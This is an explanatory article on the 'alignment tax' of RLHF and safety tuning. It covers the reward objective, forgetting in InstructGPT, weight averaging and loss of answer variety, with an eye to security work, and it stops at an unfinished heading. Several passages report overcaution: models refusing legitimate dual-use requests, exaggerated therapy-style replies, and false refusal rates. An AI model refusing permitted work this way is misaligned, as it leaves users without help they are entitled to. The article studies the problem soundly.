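# Does safety tuning with human feedback make AI models worse at specialised technical work?

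## What safety tuning does to a model and what an alignment tax is

Safety tuning is training that makes a language model decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. It comes after the model has learned most of its knowledge from text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An alignment tax is any ability or usefulness the model loses through safety tuning. Sometimes a model scores higher after the training than before it, which is a negative tax, or alignment bonus.

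One would expect the tax to be heaviest in security work, because someone who asks a model to find an exploitable flaw in a program may want to repair it or attack it, and the request can be worded the same way in both cases. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. A model may be little help with these requests for several reasons. Training may have altered its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it analyses code less well. It may be as capable as before but decline. Or a separate filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model.

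### From raw text to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about programming and much else, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this mismatch as the reason for further training. The paper introduced InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 in three steps.

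First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them instead of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

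The difference between the reward model's scores for two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of a tenth of a point means a 52% chance.

Whether this recipe makes a model safer depends on which answers people reward. During InstructGPT's training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, collected two separate sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and marked the more harmful answer, which the training then counted as the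 worse one. Models trained only on the first set (helpful-only models) were far easier to provoke.

The two aims conflicted. A reward model that had learned mainly one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because a model can score well on a harmful prompt just by recognising it and replying that it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than being useful. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

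Developers have since added other stages. Some replace the reward model with methods that adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Many also train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward in this training as coming from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". It dates the training's prominence to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Safety training for reasoning models is often a further, separate stage.

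Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that people now use "RLHF" colloquially for several overlapping approaches, and uses "post-training" for everything that follows pretraining. When somebody says that RLHF made a model worse at code, the stage responsible may therefore have involved no human feedback, and another stage may have made the same model better at code.

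### What the reinforcement learning step maximises

In its usual form the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The model in training, $\pi$, assigns a probability to each possible answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and the model's answers, so the first term is the average score, which training raises.

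The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the old one would almost never have written. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

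The penalty is there because the reward model only imitates human judgement. If the language model drifts far enough, it can find answers that score well but that people would dislike, and Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit this. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the penalty also steadies training, reduces forgetting, and keeps the outputs the model tries within the range of plausible text.

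The strength of this restraint depends heavily on $\beta$. If training ran to its theoretical end, the probability of each answer would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, then with $\beta = 1$ the finished model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is also the chance that a person would prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though the chance that a person would prefer it is still 73%.

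Real training runs stop well short of that extreme, and some use almost no penalty. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually deducted less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it.

The protection also has a gap at any value of $\beta$, because training computes the divergence only on its own prompts. Requests to generate text made up nearly half of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, and instructions about code were very rare. A model could stay close to its starting point on requests for stories and summaries while its handling of code shifted, and the computed divergence would not reflect the change.

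### Two senses of "alignment tax"

The idea of an alignment tax began as a worry about whole projects. In *Aligning adds time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a careful project to build an aligned AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that took every shortcut. He compared it to building space probes, operating systems designed for security, and rockets, and wrote that most of a rocket's cost goes into preventing it from exploding.

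Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Paul Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The published version of the talk, Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, also describes ways to lower the tax, by designing algorithms that are easier to align or transforming existing ones so that they become aligned. In this broad sense, the tax is any extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, computing power and lost performance.

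The narrow sense of "alignment tax" covers only lost performance, and it arrived once there were language models to test. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the possibility that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They tested the effect of a long prompt rather than RLHF. The prompt contained fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and they compared scores on each task with and without it. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt hurt small models but noticeably improved the scores of those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of general language ability, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changing the format of the questions affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions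 might still reduce performance.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" for a drop in performance caused by changes to a model's weights during training. InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on certain public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Since its training had put helpfulness first, the lower scores in this much-cited example were not a side effect of training it to refuse requests.

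Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, connected the two senses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, he guessed that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment causes, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the tools and data existed. A performance tax exists when an aligned model performs worse on some capability than the unaligned one.

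Leike also proposed measuring the shortfall by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He counted refusals as part of the tax too. A model that turns down legitimate requests performs worse for the people who make them, whatever its score on a standard benchmark. For a security analyst, the tax that matters is the drop in performance on legitimate tasks that alignment training or safeguards cause, measured against a stated comparison model.

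### Compared with what?

The last part of that definition matters because the result depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test, the same model scores 55 after instruction training, and the finished, safety-tuned version scores 52 (these numbers are invented). The finished version has a bonus of 12 points compared with the base model, but a tax of 3 compared with the instruction-tuned model. Both figures are correct, so people who quote one against the other are making different comparisons, not disagreeing about the results.

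| Comparison model | What the difference reflects | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All training after pretraining | It handles plain questions badly, so almost any tuning can look like a gain |
| Instruction-tuned model, before safety training | The later stages | Those stages may mix safety training with training for skill |
| Helpful-only model | Training to refuse harmful requests | Developers rarely release one, so outsiders can seldom repeat the test |
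| Refusal-reduced copy of an open model | The tendency to refuse | The alteration may disturb other abilities too |
| Same model without filters | The filters alone | It reveals nothing about changes to the weights |

The filters in the last row are safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers.

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises ability and, for large models, answered with "an almost-categorical no". They compared their trained models with the raw model. That comparison supports the claim that the training as a whole was worthwhile, but it can't show that the harmlessness training did no damage, because gains from learning to follow instructions could hide a loss from learning to refuse. Detecting such a loss requires a comparison with a model that had the same helpfulness training but no training in refusal.

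Comparing models from two different companies is even worse. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Refusal* that such models also differ in architecture, size and training data, any of which could explain the result.

### Coverage and answer quality

Even with the right comparison model, one overall score can hide what went wrong. A model that declines a task and a model that gets it wrong both receive zero on most benchmarks. A simple decomposition, which comes from Li and colleagues, pulls the two apart:

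$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times \text{answer quality}$$

Coverage is the share of requests to which the model gives a usable answer. Answer quality is the average score of the usable answers.

Suppose model A answers 98% of a set of tasks and gets 60% of those answers right. Its score is 0.98 × 0.60, or 58.8%. Model B refuses more often. It answers 85% of the tasks and gets 62% of those right, so it scores 52.7%. B would rank about six points below A on a leaderboard, but only because it refuses more tasks. If B answered as many tasks as A with the same accuracy as before, it would score 60.8%, which is higher than A's score.

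An alignment tax is easier to address when it takes the form of refusals, because refusals are visible. The user can rephrase the request or try another tool, and the developer can change which requests the model refuses. A worse answer may go unnoticed, so an analyst who gets a confident but wrong answer about where a flaw is may spend a day on the wrong part of the program.

The two models' answer-quality figures may not be comparable, because each covers only the tasks that model answered. If B refused the hardest tasks, its 62% would come from an easier set than A's 60%. A might get 65% right on that easier set, which would mean B's answers were worse. Comparing the models only on tasks that both answered avoids this problem.

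## How preference training can erase abilities learned earlier

A language model uses the same weights to translate French, summarise a news story and look for errors in a program, so training that changes them for one purpose can make the model worse at another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It lowers the quality of answers even in a model that never refuses a request.

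### How training on one task damages another

In each round of RLHF, the algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would raise the reward. If the prompts in that round ask only for stories and advice, the calculation doesn't include the effect on reading C code, even though some of the weights that change also matter for that ability.

How much harm follows depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Write $\delta$ for the total change in the weights $\theta$, and $L_{\text{old}}$ for the model's error on an old skill. For modest changes,

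$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\delta)\;\approx\;L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;+\;g^{\top}\delta\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error at the starting weights and $H$ is its curvature. If pretraining has already brought the error close to a minimum, the slope is near zero and the curvature does most of the harm. Curvature can differ enormously between directions. Take two weights, and suppose the error grows by 100 times the square of any change in the first but only by the square of any change in the second. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the error, and moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.01. If both moves raise the reward equally, nothing in the reward steers training towards the cheap one.

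The KL penalty protects an old skill only to the extent that the training prompts use it, and a rough calculation shows how weak that protection can be. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns code, and the answers to those prompts drift by 50 units of divergence, a large amount. The average divergence rises by only 0.05. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the default that Ouyang and colleagues used in these experiments, the penalty grows by only 0.001, and a tiny gain in reward on the other 999 prompts would outweigh it.

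### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models after each stage of training. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when given some solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description.

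| Test | GPT-3 | After imitating contractors' answers | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The reinforcement learning step alone lowered scores by 14 points on SQuADv2 and by about 8 points each on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score fell earlier, during imitation training, and reinforcement learning recovered a little of that loss. But the score on a test of whether one statement follows from another rose from 61.4 for GPT-3 to 71.1 after RLHF.

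Some of these losses may come from a change in how the model answers rather than from forgetting. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the imitation-trained model only 15.8. With examples, the imitation-trained model did slightly better than GPT-3, so it is very unlikely to have forgotten how to compare numbers. It had more likely learned a different way of answering, and the examples brought back the old one. DROP's score measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence scores badly.

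The remedy in the last column of the table was to keep rehearsing. Alongside each RLHF update, the researchers also trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original training text. This adds a term to the objective:

$$+\;\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The term is the average log-probability that the model gives to pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In effect, it restores part of $L_{\text{old}}$, so a change that damages old skills now lowers the objective. In trials on a 1.3-billion-parameter version, a weight of 20 or more recovered the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and a weight of 27.8 worked well at every model size. Contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as before. The extra text doubled the training time, but the whole RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

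A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, using the original GPT-3 as the frozen copy, but the reading scores never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. One would expect this if few of the training prompts exercised those reading skills.

### The trade-off between reward and retained ability

None of InstructGPT's losses came from training it to refuse requests. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to safety tuning, because they used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with public pretraining text, on chatbot conversations, then used that version as the baseline for measuring all losses.

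In the main method, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers trained the model on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds. They then tested the model on common-sense questions (four benchmarks), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. As training continued and the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The loss of ability therefore depended on how long training lasted, and a developer who stopped earlier would lose less ability but also gain less reward.

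Lin and colleagues tried many ways of softening this trade-off. They stopped early, penalised changes to the weights, restricted training to a small set of added weights, and penalised departures from the old model's predictions. Each of these preserved old abilities and gave up some reward. To compare them fairly, the researchers ran each at several strengths and looked at how much ability remained for a given reward. The simplest method beat nearly all the others. It takes the weights before and after RLHF and mixes them:

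$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

Mixing also outperformed the KL penalty in training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Rehearsing pretraining text did better than mixing on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. This fits the InstructGPT results, where OpenAI's researchers chose the amount of rehearsal based on two reading tests and the model's translation score stayed three points below GPT-3's.

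Lin and colleagues suspect that rehearsal has limited success because it can cover so little of the pretraining text. Their largest sample held 1.6 billion of the text's 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 0.13%. A sample that small may contain very few of the passages that sustain a narrow skill such as exploit analysis, though they tested neither code nor security.

### Why mixing old and new weights works

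Take a single weight that is 0.40 before RLHF and 0.90 after it. Suppose the old skills are at their best at 0.40, the reward is highest at 0.90, and each gets worse with the square of the distance from its best point. With $a = 0.5$ the mixed weight is

$$0.5\times0.90 + 0.5\times0.40 = 0.65$$

The weight has moved halfway to the reward's best point, so the old skills suffer a quarter of the full damage while the model keeps three quarters of the reward gain.

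This explains why a compromise can sacrifice little performance, but not why mixing should work better than stopping training halfway, which could reach the same 0.65 in this example. In a real model, with billions of weights, the two methods produce different weights. Lin and colleagues argue that mixing works better because the models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features, meaning patterns in the text that help with a task, and a mixture can draw on both sets.

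In a theoretical analysis of a simplified classifier, if two models each use $n$ unreliable features and share $n_o$ of them, then on similar tasks their average is as accurate as one model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ features. Two models with ten features each and none in common average into the equivalent of a twenty-feature model, but if they share all ten, averaging gains nothing. In this theory, averaging also gains nothing when the two tasks are unrelated.

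According to the theory, mixing should help most in the early layers, because they represent words and other basic features that conversation and translation both need. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and mixed one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Mixing the first block improved both the reward and the old skills.

In the full layer-by-layer version, called heterogeneous model averaging, each block gets its own value of $a$ while the average stays fixed. With three blocks and an average of 0.4, the values might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A weight that went from 0.40 to 0.90 in training would then become 0.70 in the first block, 0.60 in the second or 0.50 in the third. The researchers collected about 2,000 high-scoring answers from the model after RLHF, then searched for the values of $a$ that made those answers most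 probable. This search requires no examples of the old skills. Three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more blocks let the search fit the reward too closely.

The researchers repeated the test on Zephyr-7B-β, a model built from the open model Mistral-7B using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Layer-by-layer mixing raised its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, while its common-sense score barely changed. Its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of helpfulness also rose, from 8.10% to 9.32%. Mixing recovered only a little, but these gains don't measure how much the model had lost in preference training.

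The researchers set $a$ to 0.2 for these models, the value they recommend in general. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that preference training made, which is surprisingly little given that alignment performance was undamaged.

Mixing may not be a dependable solution. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. Harmon counted the individual questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and the reverse. An average score can hide both changes. If a model loses 50 of 1,000 questions and gains 80 others, its score rises by three percentage points despite the losses. A better overall coding score would therefore not rule out a loss on one class of security flaw. In base models given supervised training, reinforcement learning or both, Harmon found low to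 moderate forgetting, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

### The same training, opposite results

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a way to turn preference training up and down after it has finished. They began with base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, trained them on dialogues, and then added a copy of the bottom layer. They trained only this added layer, with DPO, on comparisons that favoured honest, harmless and helpful answers. In use, the model computes its scores for the next word both with and without the added layer, and combines them:

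$$\text{score} = \lambda\,\text{score}_{\text{with}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{score}_{\text{without}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the model before preference training, and at $\lambda = 1$ it gives the model after training. At $\lambda = 2$ it extrapolates, moving the scores twice as far as the training did. GSM8K tests models on school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common falsehoods.

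| Setting | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 82.22 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 54.29 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 72.71 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 56.90 |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 65.50 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 61.07 |

Qwen's score fell by nearly 17 points, from 82.22 to 65.50, under an exaggerated version of the training. The training itself lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 9.5 points and raised Llama's by 3.6. Both models became more truthful. A loss measured in one model is a poor predictor of the effect on another, since the same method and preference data changed the two models' mathematics scores in opposite directions.

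Preference training also did not erase Qwen's ability. The original layers stayed frozen, so setting $\lambda$ back to 0 restores the full score of 82.22. The added layer instead changed the signals that reached the original layers. The tests gave no solved examples, so some of the lost points could again reflect a change in how the model set out its answers.

Qwen also got worse at continuing a conversation. On a test with two questions in a row, its score for the first answer rose from 7.43 to 8.21 out of 10 at $\lambda = 1$, but its score for the second fell from 7.01 to 6.70, and to 5.58 at $\lambda = 2$. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers. In a follow-up experiment, they first gave the model an extra round of training on longer dialogues, and its second score at $\lambda = 2$ was 7.06.

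However, their own results show that this explanation is incomplete. When they ran ordinary DPO on the same data, adjusting all the weights rather than one added layer, Qwen's second score rose to 7.80, so confining the training to one layer may have contributed to the damage. They ran the mathematics test only on the version with the added layer, so ordinary DPO might have lowered Qwen's mathematics score by much less than 9.5 points.

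### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning did more damage to reading and translation than the imitation stage before it. Two studies from 2025 suggest the opposite. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters new skills in mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies with different settings, some to imitate supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, where scores fell substantially after imitation but hardly changed after reinforcement learning.

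*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The earlier abilities it tracked included handling harmful requests, because later training often weakens safety behaviour as well as skill.

Both studies attribute the difference to whose answers the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written, known as on-policy data. Suppose a model gives three correct answers to a question 50%, 29% and 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 20%. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score by removing the wrong answers and scaling up the correct ones in proportion, a divergence of $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ from the old model. If the model instead learns to imitate perfectly a set of supplied answers that always use the rarest solution, the divergence is $\log(1/0.01)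 \approx 4.6$, about twenty times as much.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in their language models. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, as one would expect if the direction of a change matters more than its size.

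The KL penalty does not explain why the models kept their earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and when Chen and colleagues removed theirs, the results stayed about the same except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised training can also protect earlier abilities if the model learns from its own outputs. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit from replaying a model's own outputs during supervised training on a series of tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average drop in score on earlier tasks shrank from 13.93 points to 0.65 with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 with a budget of 1%.

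RLHF can erase earlier abilities even when a model trains on its own recent answers. Lin and colleagues trained their model this way, and it still lost reading and translation ability. Their procedure closely resembles one that Shenfeld and colleagues found caused little forgetting, in which the model learns from its own correct answers. The main difference is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward stops pushing the model to change once it always answers correctly. A reward model can nearly always give some other answer a slightly higher score, so the push continues and the model drifts further. This could plausibly explain the different results, but the studies also used different models and tasks, and none of these experiments changed only the reward.

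There is even less evidence about code. Shenfeld and colleagues included HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, among their six benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues looked at code only through selected examples, and Lin, Zhu, Chen and their respective colleagues did not test it in their experiments. None of the five studies tested security work. Apart from InstructGPT, their language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and size may matter a good deal, since Bai and colleagues found that the same training improved large models and made small ones worse.

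If forgetting works as these experiments suggest, models are most likely to lose the skills that later training seldom exercises. Developers now train heavily on programming tasks that software can check, so everyday coding is probably well protected. Unusual work, such as tracing a memory error through unfamiliar machine code, would be more at risk.

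## How preference training narrows answers and distorts confidence

A model can keep every skill it had and still become less useful if training leads it to give the same answer nearly every time. Most benchmarks don't detect this because they take one answer per question, but it matters for some technical work that depends on many attempts. An automated repair tool, for example, may use a model to generate dozens of patches, test them all and keep one that passes, which only helps if the patches differ. An analyst with a long list of possible bugs, by contrast, needs the model's confidence to match how often it is right.

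### Why training favours the popular answer

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ over the model's own answers. To show that the formula given earlier for the theoretical end of training maximises this average, write it as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

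where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. A smaller $\beta$ shifts more of $\pi^*$'s probability to high-scoring answers.

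Suppose a model has three ways to repair a memory error. It adds a length check 60% of the time, switches to a safer library function 30% of the time, and changes the type of a variable 10% of the time. Only the type change removes this particular bug, but raters find the other two easier to follow, and the reward model scores the three patches 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. (All these numbers are invented.)

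| | Length check | Library function | Type change | Chance that 16 attempts include the type change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 60% | 30% | 10% | 81% |
| $\beta=1$ | 73.3% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 52% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 82.9% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 26% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0008% | 0.01% |

A benchmark that scored only the model's most probable answer would give the same result in every row, because that answer is always the length check. But a repair tool that tried 16 patches would usually succeed before RLHF and almost never in the last row, where the type change appears about once in 130,000 attempts.

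The damage depends on the reward as much as on $\beta$. If a program ran the tests and gave the type change a reward of 1 and the other patches 0, the same formula with $\beta=0.1$ would raise the type change's share from 10% to 99.96%. In theory, a right-or-wrong reward keeps correct answers in their old proportions to one another, while preference training also narrows the range of correct answers if raters prefer some of them to others.

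### Variety after RLHF

Real models' answers become less varied after RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared a version trained only to imitate human summaries with one that then went through RLHF. The RLHF version wrote better summaries of Reddit posts, and also of news articles, which were not in its training data. Among models trained to follow instructions, those with RLHF also did much better on unfamiliar requests with several steps.

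The researchers then had each summarising model write 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF version's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, of how far the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests of variety in the instruction-following models also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts and those models write longer ones.

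The formula implies that a larger $\beta$ should preserve more of the starting model's variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. They did not explain why. The formula describes only the theoretical endpoint of training, so it shows the direction of the reward's effect but can't predict how varied a particular model will be.

Some other preference methods also reduce variety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, started from an imitation-trained LLaMA model of the same size and used a mixture of general and safety examples. It compared PPO and DPO with two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO combines preference learning and imitation in one objective. The paper also tested best-of-16,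 which picks the answer the reward model scores highest out of 16 and does not change the model's weights. The table gives results on a safety test that was not part of the training data.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.1% | 1.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 1.7% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.2% |

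PPO, DPO and KTO all made answers more alike in meaning than imitation training alone did. ORPO did not, but it was the weakest of the four methods on safety. When the researchers averaged three measures of variety, the methods scored about the same. Factual accuracy was similar across methods on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar kinds, DPO and KTO did best and imitation training alone did worst, so the methods that reduced variety did not make answers less accurate.

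Janiak and colleagues kept the divergence from the starting model below 6 during PPO training because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. They used both safety examples and ordinary preferences with every preference method, so their experiment can't separate the two effects on the variety of answers.

### Which stage of training does the narrowing

RLHF is not always the main cause of narrower answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed that variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

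| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think is a reasoning model that was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million solutions written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think as it was after this stage and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety in its answers. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their answers stayed varied but were far less accurate, scoring 50–61% on GSM8K compared with Think's 93%.

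In both full versions, imitation removed more variety than preference training did. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made little difference on average, but on GSM8K it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The theory that equally correct answers keep their proportions does not rule this out, because it assumes a KL penalty and Olmo 3's developers used none in this stage. Without that penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so a model can drift towards whichever method it already uses most.

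Lower variety can also be an improvement if the answers that disappear are wrong. Differences among correct programs accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

Even so, narrowness may have hurt coding performance. Think solved more of HumanEval than Instruct with one attempt per problem (87.7% against 81.2%), but less with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). The difference at 16 attempts is only about four of the test's 164 problems, and some of the test overlaps with the training data. A comparison in algebra is clearer because both models, Think with its reasoning turned off and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, got about 49% of the problems right in one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

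Preference training can also produce more usable variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 programming tasks that specified a program's input but not its purpose. They had Llama models and their variants write 32 programs per task, ran them all, and counted two programs as different only if their outputs differed. Preference-trained models wrote more distinct working programs than imitation-trained or base models, even though a larger share of their working programs were duplicates.

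Suppose one model writes 10 working programs, 8 of them distinct, and another writes 24, of which 14 are distinct. A larger share of the second model's programs are repeats, but it still gives a search more distinct programs to try. However, Shypula and colleagues counted a program as working if it ran without errors and returned something. A security patch also has to remove the flaw, and the patch that does may be among the unusual ones that preference training makes rarer.

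### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

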